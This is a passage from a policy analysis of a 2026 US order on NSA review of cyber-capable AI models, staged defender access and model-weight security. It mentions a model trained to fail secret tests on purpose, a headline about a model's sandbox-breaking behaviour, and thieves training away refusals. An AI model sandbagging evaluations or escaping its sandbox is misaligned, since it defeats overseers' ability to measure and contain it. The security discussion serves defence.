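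Suppose that on day 20 the NSA finds that Heron can do something much worse than the company knew. The order doesn't list possible outcomes. Officials could ask the company to wait, but the company could refuse. The government could also turn to another law. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a fixed set of outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of set length to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. Officials would give written reasons for their decision, and if they didn't decide in time, the company could go ahead with the release. This default would give officials a reason to finish on time, but it would also reward a company for answering their questions slowly.

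The company and the government then select partners, but the order has no criteria for choosing them. After the release the company keeps improving Heron, and it's unclear when a new version needs a new review. Sacks wrote that the framework applies to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not to "incremental version numbers", but he was giving his understanding in a social media post, and the order contains no such rule. The order also doesn't explain how a model loses the label, which will give defenders little information once ordinary models can do what Heron did.

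### The framework that nobody published

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by its 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Many observers had expected to read the framework because the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

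The next day, White House staff went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, Forlini reports. Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from people briefed on such meetings. They told Axios that it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those terms. A smaller developer that was not invited therefore could not tell whether the rules applied to it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that critics of the secrecy also feared the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start.

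The exclusion of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run and alter, is a larger change. The order refers simply to "AI models". Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a review before release is the government's best chance to influence what happens. But the administration also wants the world to adopt American open models. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) notes that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said so at a security conference on the day the White House told developers about the exclusion.

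Chinese developers would probably not have taken part anyway. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3. The NSA can test an open model without permission once its weights are public, but by then attackers have access to it too.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in early September that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before release and called the process "productive", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. His account doesn't show whether Astra received the label, how long the review lasted or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. In July, before the framework was complete, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Neither companies nor officials have to disclose a review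 or its result, CBS News reports, so the number of reviews is unknown.

The process may also affect allies. Politico reported in September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior official saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the order's text, which has no rule about foreign governments, though the unpublished framework might have one. The request did not end British testing before release, since UK AISI examined GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

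By mid-October the framework was still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several things outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers, who may read it and whether it prevents sharing with foreign governments. Conner's title also calls the system "de facto" licensing. Whether that description is accurate depends on how much pressure developers feel to take part.

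On 4 October Trump created another body that could change the arrangement, the Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's new term for AI. It is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and has 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and is considering requiring developers to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's findings will also cover standards for advanced models. At its first meeting the group set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and planned a study of AI risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. None of these reports mentions a change to the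 benchmark or to the NSA's role, but the recommendations are not due until around the start of February 2027.

Members of the group met six companies on 3 December about a separate, voluntary White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor their models' safety by the end of the year. If those auditors publish anything, outsiders might learn more about the models from them than from the NSA.

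### Why the NSA, when CAISI already tests models?

The NSA won a dispute within the government over who should evaluate models. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over the question in May, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, argued that month that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools (Defense One, 2026). The agency both tracks intruders and breaks into foreign networks itself, so it has practical experience of what the benchmark is meant to measure.

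CAISI keeps its voluntary agreements with developers, which allow classified testing. The order does not explain how CAISI's work fits with the NSA's. CAISI might run some of the tests the NSA bases its verdict on, or a developer might go through two separate reviews of the same model.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI days after the order to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. News reports of the pause prompted Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). Any pause was incomplete, because CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. CAISI's testing was not fully open before the order either. Its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according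 to the Congressional Research Service.

The NSA is interested in more than judging these models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry event in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. That would include far more than the order's covered models. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, helps explain the difference because it directs security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. Kosiba did not make clear whether he meant ordinary commercial use, copies inside government systems or early access for testing, and he did not name any company that had provided an unreleased model.

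Defense One also cites a New York Times report that the NSA was already trying out versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones. An agency that wants a model for its own operations has some reason to set the threshold low, because covering more models would give it more early access. There's no public evidence that the NSA has done so, but nobody outside the process could check.

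### Does the test have to be secret?

A published test is easy to spoil. A developer could train a model on the tasks, and a high score would then show only that the model had memorised the answers. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could train its model to fail only those tasks. Publication could also help a foreign intelligence service. If the NSA built a task around a flaw that such a service was using, and the service saw the task, it would know that the NSA had found the flaw and would switch to another. Hickok (2026), one of the order's sharper critics, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

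Both are good reasons to hide the tasks but much weaker reasons to hide the framework. A public statement that officials had reviewed Heron for 22 days and found it covered would reveal no exploit. Thieves could infer from it that Heron's weights were worth stealing, but OpenAI had already let them infer the same about Astra by calling that model Critical. Deliberate failure is also less of a worry in a voluntary scheme, because a developer that doesn't want the label can decline to submit its model. The incentive to cheat will grow if staying out puts developers at a disadvantage.

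Hickok objects to the lack of oversight. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Outside researchers cannot find out how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, but asks for rules that developers, customers and members of Congress can understand. She wants officials to publish statistics on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided, and to give prompt notice of any restriction.

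Hickok compares the order unfavourably with how the government evaluates other products, such as drugs. The comparison supports her argument for openness but is weaker on developers' rights. A drug company cannot sell a medicine without approval, so it badly needs to be given reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. Heron's developer can ignore the NSA and release the model. How far it deserves the same protections depends on whether it could do that without being punished in some other way.

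Secrecy also makes political misuse harder to rule out. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over a different label, "supply-chain risk". If the NSA made an adverse finding about an Anthropic model for purely technical reasons, the agency would have no public standard to cite in defence of its finding.

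Liu's objection would hold even if everyone involved were honest. The Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. An error like the misconfigured router in Zero Energy could give a harmless model the label, and a different error could leave a dangerous model without it.

### A public line and secret tests

De Mooy suggests a compromise modelled on export control. For decades the United States published the technical limits that brought a product under its rules, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, but kept its methods of assessment classified. A company could look up the limit and know its obligations. For AI, officials could publish the types of hacking ability that trigger a review and keep the tests secret.

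Hacking ability is much harder to measure than the length of a key. Anyone who counts the bits in a key gets the same answer, but a model's hacking score depends on the tasks, the tools and the computing budget. The amount of computation used in training is closer to a key length, and a company can work it out before training starts. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. De Mooy warns that training computation is only a rough screen, because better methods get more ability from the same computation, and a small amount of further training can change what a finished model can do.

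She also wants developers to be able to predict, before training ends, whether they will face a review. A computing threshold would allow this more reliably than a capability threshold. Even OpenAI realised only weeks before Astra's release that the model might be Critical. Her proposal therefore works best in two stages. Companies would use a public computing threshold to predict whether they will face a review, and tests of what the model can do would then decide the label.

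The capability threshold could still be public in general terms. OpenAI's definition of Critical is short and contains no test questions, and a government version could be similar. Officials would keep considerable discretion because they would have to interpret words such as "many" and "well-protected", as OpenAI does. But developers would know what the NSA was looking for, and an adversary would learn almost nothing about what the agency can detect.

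Publishing the threshold would not show whether the secret tests measure it properly. To address this, Liu proposes that the defence department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are independent organisations that do long-term research for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The ones she names have secure premises, staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity, and existing contracts with the department. They don't rely on AI developers for funding, so they have no financial stake in whether a model gets the label. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do under FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

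This would answer the objection about undetected mistakes fairly well. It would do less for public accountability, since the centres' reports would probably be classified too. The centres are also less independent of the government than of developers. The NSA belongs to the department that would appoint them and already pays for much of their work, so they might hesitate to say that the benchmark was badly designed. Liu accepts that another layer of review takes time and money. But the centres could do much of the work before a model arrived, by attempting the tasks themselves and looking for shortcuts, so the review need not take up much of a developer's 30 days.

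## Who gets a powerful cyber model first?

If Heron's developer sold the model to everyone at once, a criminal gang and the maker of a hospital's record system would start looking for the same flaws on the same day. In a staged release, the developer gives the model first to chosen defenders so they can repair software before attackers have an equally good tool. Executive Order 14409 gives officials a role in choosing those defenders, but Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen many of them before Trump signed it.

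### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's programme began on 7 April 2026 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners. Seven are large technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The others are the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

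Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It set the price for participants at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Its thousand runs over OpenBSD had cost under $20,000, so $100 million would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size, which probably left few partners short of computing.

On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Many of the new members maintain code that other organisations rely on, and some work in power, water and healthcare, which were largely missing from the first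 group. Each member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't check whether they fit this description.

Anthropic then widened access through its products. In August, it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that the successor model would scan code inside Claude Security, a tool for business customers. Security professionals apply for models with fewer safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. On 6 October, Anthropic split the programme into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into one called Specialized Access. By November, Enterprise customers could use the newest version through Claude Security without joining the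 verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The public gets the same underlying model under the name Fable. Its filters block high-risk tasks such as writing exploits and pass those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Glasswing began as early access for some users and has become a lasting restriction on who can use the full model, so a security firm without verification won't get it by waiting.

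Safeguards may now separate the two groups more than raw ability does. In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5, a generally available model, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. (Both models may have read about some of these flaws in training.)

### Counting the repairs

Anthropic claimed that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, reported 400 of them. The public can check hardly any of the flaws, because most are in the partners' own software and Anthropic withheld the details. Some indirect evidence supports the claim, such as a Palo Alto Networks release that contained over five times the usual number of patches.

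In Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% to be real flaws. Of the real flaws, 69% kept a high or critical rating. That looks clearly worse than the 89% exact agreement on severity in April's much smaller review, though the two measures differ.

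Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, partly because most of the 90-day deadlines had not yet passed.

Nearly five months after the launch, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger for VulnCheck, an outside firm that sells data on vulnerabilities, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic by then claimed 26,153 findings, but the ledger listed only 2,736, of which maintainers had fixed 202. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. For flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity grades, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

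Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its reviewed findings are real, because the ledger has more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones. That comparison doesn't refute the claim, since the 247 entries are 9% of the ledger, about the share expected if 91.4% of findings are real, and most of the rest are still open. But only 45% of the 449 entries with an outcome were fixed. That share will probably rise, because a maintainer can dismiss a false report faster than repair a real flaw.

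Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for moving data between computers, had results worse than either figure. Of the five findings he received, three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. UK AISI's tests only partly support him. In April, Mythos Preview was ahead of anything the institute had tested, though GPT-5.5 soon did about as well. Schneier also objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks for trust. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but less excuse for totals that don't add up.

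### Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI has sorted users into tiers from early on. In April it offered a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber to selected organisations through Trusted Access for Cyber and committed $10 million in credits, according to Developments Today's *A cyber defense program built around controlled access*. In May it followed with Daybreak, which CyberScoop described as having three levels. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 for ordinary work, verified security staff got a version suited to defensive tasks such as checking patches, and a small group got GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work under tighter controls.

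In August OpenAI reorganised the upper levels. According to Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*, Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol with adjusted safeguards, and Daybreak Red offers specialised models for riskier research. One of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, can search for zero-days and link several exploits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Defenders had been asking for a model like this, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models were refusing many of their requests.

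OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* forbids users to share or resell their access, or to test a system without its owner's permission. These rules help OpenAI close an account after misuse, but only if OpenAI notices the misuse. A separate partner programme lets approved security companies build the models into products they sell. OpenAI quotes one of them, Akamai, as "encouraged" by early results and looking forward to evaluating possible uses. This endorsement comes from a business partner and gives no count of flaws found or fixed.

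OpenAI was stricter with Astra. According to a news summary on Fast Feed, it planned a public version but limited the advanced cyber abilities at launch to selected partners in Daybreak Blue. When Astra went on general sale in September, most buyers therefore did not get the abilities that had led to its Critical label.

### What officials can do for a rural hospital

Officials were involved in Glasswing before the order gave them a part in choosing partners, since Anthropic said that it had worked with the US government for several weeks before the June expansion. They have also used stronger means. After the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, the government let Fable 5 return once the company had added filters, but Mythos 5 came back for a smaller group of users, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. (The government also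 limited the rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.)

Section 2(c) covers security tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, organisations that a developer would never choose for first access. It gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives and other guidance. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* welcomes the attention to such "highly vulnerable targets". But CISA's directives bind only federal agencies, so they can't require a developer to serve a hospital, and they can't give the hospital money to pay for the service.

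Nearby clauses in the order don't fill the gap. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, directs the White House budget office to look for grant money for applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection", which would help the makers of scanning tools more than their users. It also expands a federal hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists, but doesn't provide for placing any of them in a local water company.

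A rural hospital would have limited use for Mythos 5 even if it had access. It buys its record system and scanners from vendors, so it usually has neither the source code to search nor the right to change it. The model could still help it find machines with missing patches or insecure settings. But if the model listed 40 missing patches, and each took the hospital's only technician two hours to test and install, the work would take two full weeks, much of it at night, when the machines are free. Some devices would be too old to patch, so the hospital would have to replace them or disconnect them from the network.

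Such operators mainly need technicians, spare equipment so they can take a machine out of service, and suppliers that keep supporting what they sell. Anthropic's advice to network defenders includes measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping thorough logs. Giving the model to vendors may help the hospital more than giving it to the hospital directly, because one vendor's repair reaches all its customers. Security companies can also supply some of the missing labour. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* tells organisations that want Daybreak's abilities to contact their security provider, which does little for a hospital that can't afford one.

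### How long is the head start?

Adding the early-access periods to the time needed to install patches helps estimate whether staged release leaves enough time. The estimate allows the full 30 days that a developer may give the government, then 60 days for partners, roughly the time between Mythos Preview reaching its partners in April and the general release of Fable 5 in June. The 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study by the American telecoms company Verizon, puts the median time to patch a known exploited flaw at 43 days, which brings the total to 133 days. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, says that his firm, Qualys, contributed an analysis of over a billion repair records, and that defenders are working harder and still falling behind.

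Attackers are waiting for a comparable model that they can download and run without supervision. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released 4 months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released 5 months before it. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost 7 months older. The institute therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. V4-Pro did worse on the range than a model released 7 months earlier, so the estimate better describes GLM-5.2.

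Four months is about 122 days and seven is about 213. The spare time depends on when the lag starts:

| The lag starts when | Days from then to the median patch | Spare days, 4-month lag | Spare days, 7-month lag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| the government gets the model | 133 | −11 | 80 |
| partners get the model | 103 | 19 | 110 |
| the public gets the model | 43 | 79 | 170 |

The right starting point for measuring the lag depends on how the followers catch up. If they make the same advances through their own research, the lag may start before the government even sees the model, and a month of government testing uses up time that defenders need. If they train on the outputs of a released model (distillation), they can't start until they can use it, so each week of restricted access also delays the attackers. UK AISI measured the lag between release dates, and the closed models in its comparison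 had no long partner stage, so we can't tell from its data which case applies.

The calculation favours defenders. It assumes that every fix is ready when the partner period ends, but a partner may find a serious flaw on day 60. If the maintainer then takes the full 90 days that Anthropic's disclosure policy allows, the median installation is patched 193 days after partners first got the model. That is 71 days late with a 4-month lag and only 20 days early with a 7-month lag. Half of all installations are patched even later, and owners probably patch flaws that attackers are already using faster than the new ones that Mythos finds. A federal agency that met a 14-day CISA deadline would patch 29 days sooner than the median.

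Attackers may also get a comparable model sooner than the table implies, because they don't need an open one. OpenAI had GPT-5.5, a model of similar ability, on general sale by May. One company's staged release does little to delay attackers if the safeguards on a competitor's model fail.

However, open models may take longer than 7 months to match Mythos Preview. UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump of April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, or 8 to 14 months after Glasswing began.

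So the head start is probably long enough for well-run organisations to install the fixes that arrive early, but too short for most of the findings in Anthropic's ledger, which were still unfixed after nearly five months. More time with the model would not help much with those, because the delay comes from people checking and repairing what it has already found.

### Who is left out

Early access is also worth money. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security services, had access to the model, and competitors outside the programme had no equal tool to offer their customers. JPMorganChase could use it to check its systems while other banks waited for access.

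The usual defence is that these companies were chosen for their reach. This is convincing for some of them, such as Microsoft, whose repairs to Windows also make its competitors' customers safer. It is less convincing for a security firm that uses the model to win contracts. A developer could offer early access on easier terms for repairing one's own widely used code than for selling a service. It could also require partners to share what they learn, as Anthropic says Glasswing's members have been doing.

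In her paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu proposes making such distinctions public. She wants NIST to consult the heads of the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on function. An applicant would qualify because of what it does, such as maintaining code that hospitals run, regardless of its size or its relations with the White House. Anthropic's figure of 100 million people is already a rough criterion of this kind, but the company applies it in private and nobody can appeal.

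If the criteria were published with a list of partners, thieves could learn from it where to look for access to the model. NIST could instead publish the criteria and the number of partners in each sector, without naming them. Rejected applicants would at least know what they had failed to show. Officials would still have to choose among qualified applicants while places were scarce, so the proposal would reduce favouritism but not rule it out.

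In June, only about 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, which Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need. Small firms could use Opus 4.8 by then, which finds many flaws but fewer of the subtle ones. Open-source maintainers got the $4 million in donations, then a $35 million fund in August. But money and access don't give volunteers more time, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

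Allied countries' access to powerful cyber models depends on decisions made in California and Washington. The first 50 or so partners were mostly American companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). The June expansion included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Citing unnamed sources, Latent Space's brief digest *Expanding Project Glasswing* adds the South Korean companies Samsung and SK and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain. Britain has also had early versions through UK AISI, but access for testing doesn't by itself fix the software that British hospitals use.

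Allies benefit from American access when they use the same products, since a patch for Windows or Firefox protects computers in Britain and Japan as well as in the United States. They benefit much less when only one country uses the software, such as a national tax system or health record program. American partners have little reason to search that code for flaws, but attackers with an equally capable model can search it as easily as any other code. Anthropic's Dianne Penn said in November that Mythos 5.2 would go to more firms in the United States and abroad. After the June restrictions, however, a foreign ministry that builds its defences around the model has to plan for the possibility that the US government will withdraw it.

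## How must developers protect the models themselves?

Staged release gives defenders a head start only if attackers don't get the model in the meantime. Someone who stole the weights of Mythos Preview could run the model without Anthropic monitoring its use and train away its refusals, which takes far less computing power than building a model. Developers also hold their models' reports on unpatched flaws, and an intruder might steal those reports even without getting the weights.

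### Four ways to lose a model

Theft of the weights does the most lasting damage. The weights are a file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and the developer may never notice. The developer can't recall a stolen copy or improve its safeguards.

Unauthorised use is easier to stop than theft of the weights. Someone who gets into an account, or into the systems of a supplier with access, can send the model requests but doesn't get the weights, and the developer can cut them off. They can still do harm before that happens. A Chinese espionage group used Claude to break into a few organisations before Anthropic caught it in 2025.

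A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. This works well for hacking because the copier can run each exploit and keep only the answers that worked. Filters on the public version help because they stop the model from writing exploits for the copier to collect. Trusted partners use the model with fewer filters, so their accounts are more useful to a copier.

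Insiders make all of this easier because they already have access that an outsider would have to gain. They also know how the developer builds its models, and securing the weights doesn't protect that knowledge. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by the American research institute RAND, identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of it. The recipient would still have to train a model, so such a leak helps attackers more slowly than stolen weights do.

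### The Mythos leak

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account that they were a handful of people in a private chat group, one of whom worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed where the model was using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a start-up involved in AI training. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, they guessed its web address.

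Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but that it still had access about two weeks after the launch. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence of any effect on its own core systems. Neither account describes theft of the weights. This was unauthorised use, which Anthropic could end once it knew. But a company that had withheld the model from the public as too dangerous should not have relied on an address being hard to guess. (It had also left details of the model in a database open to the public, which is how Fortune learned that the model existed.)

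David Lindner, head of information security at the firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports him. If each of *n* people has a small chance *q* of leaking access in a year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With 2,000 people and a one in 10,000 chance each, this comes to about 18%. Project Glasswing's membership grew fourfold in June, and the same growth here, to 8,000 users, would raise the chance to 55%. Each new partner therefore helps repair software but also shortens the head start that partners can expect.

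Lindner also said that if a chat group could get in, China already had. This is speculation, because he offered no evidence of Chinese access and the group had a contractor among its members. Planning for the possibility is still reasonable, because a state could recruit a contractor too.

### Five levels of security

Discussions of model security usually use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND in 2024. Irregular, whose chief executive was a co-author, says the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each. It then defines five security levels by the attacker that a developer should be able to stop:

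- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional criminals looking for easy targets.
- **Level 3:** organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
- **Level 4:** routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies.
- **Level 5:** operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The lower levels require the precautions any careful company takes, such as patching quickly and requiring a second proof of identity at login. From level 3 on, the developer must also guard against theft by its own staff. It keeps the weights on a few closely monitored systems, limits how many people can access them, and hires outside specialists to try to steal the weights. Level 5 also calls for isolated networks, special hardware that lets a model answer requests without exposing its weights, and physical limits on how much data can leave.

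Limits on outgoing data work because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, has a trillion weights of one byte each, which makes a one-terabyte file. A busy service might send out a million tokens a second, or about 4 megabytes. If the developer capped all outgoing traffic at that rate, a thief who took over the whole connection would need almost three days to copy the file, and customers would notice that the service had stopped. A thief who used only 1% of the connection to avoid being noticed would need more than nine months, and by then Heron might no longer be worth stealing. A cap doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the developer also has to control access to the building.

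Level 5 is very hard to meet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn it into a detailed standard for data centres, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. A developer cannot test its defences against methods it doesn't know about, so it has to rely on isolation and government help.

### Where developers stand

Developers don't publish their position on RAND's scale, according to *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker estimated that most frontier developers had roughly finished level 2 and were moving towards level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. This is one person's informed guess, and developers may have improved since. It is consistent with Anthropic's statement when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company claimed protection against most criminal groups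 but not against a state that had singled it out, which corresponds to about level 3.

A level-3 developer is poorly protected against the foreign intelligence services that would gain most from a model like Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Level 3 is also meant to protect against insiders, and the chat group got into Mythos Preview with a contractor's help. That incident suggests that a developer's rating should cover its suppliers, though one incident at a supplier doesn't show how well Anthropic guards the weights themselves.

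Outside specialists can check a developer's security, but the public rarely sees what they find. Keeping the details private makes sense, since a list of weaknesses would help a thief. A statement that an independent firm had tested the developer against level 3 would reveal very little, and it would give customers and governments more than the developer's word.

### What the law requires

European and American state rules both cover the security of models, with very different penalties:

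| Rule | Who must comply | What they must show | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with over 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue | A published framework that covers, among other things, the security of unreleased weights | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
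| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers, much as in California | A similar published framework | A state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The maximum European fine for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. A fine of $1 million would hardly matter to a company of that size, although the publicity might matter.

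Article 55(1)(d), reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" but doesn't define "adequate". Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI. A company that signs the code sets its own "Security Goal", in which it names the attackers it intends to stop. It then sends the AI Office a report describing its security measures and how they meet the goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. The code's listed measures include multi-factor login and limits on sharing devices and accounts, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A company that replaces a listed measure has to show that the substitute works as well.

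The code therefore doesn't set a RAND level for any model. A company could aim for a low level, but it would have to justify that choice to the AI Office in writing. It must also give the office any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. This is the clearest way for a regulator to get the results of an outside check.

The AI Office may get this information late. A company normally submits its report by the time it puts the model on the market, but the office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company provides an interim version. That version must explain why the company is releasing the model and describe any major changes in the wider risks, but it doesn't have to cover security, so the office could lack the security information for the first three weeks of sales. Companies may also leave out whatever their national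 security laws require them to withhold, which for an American developer might include the results of a classified test.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported them on 26 August.

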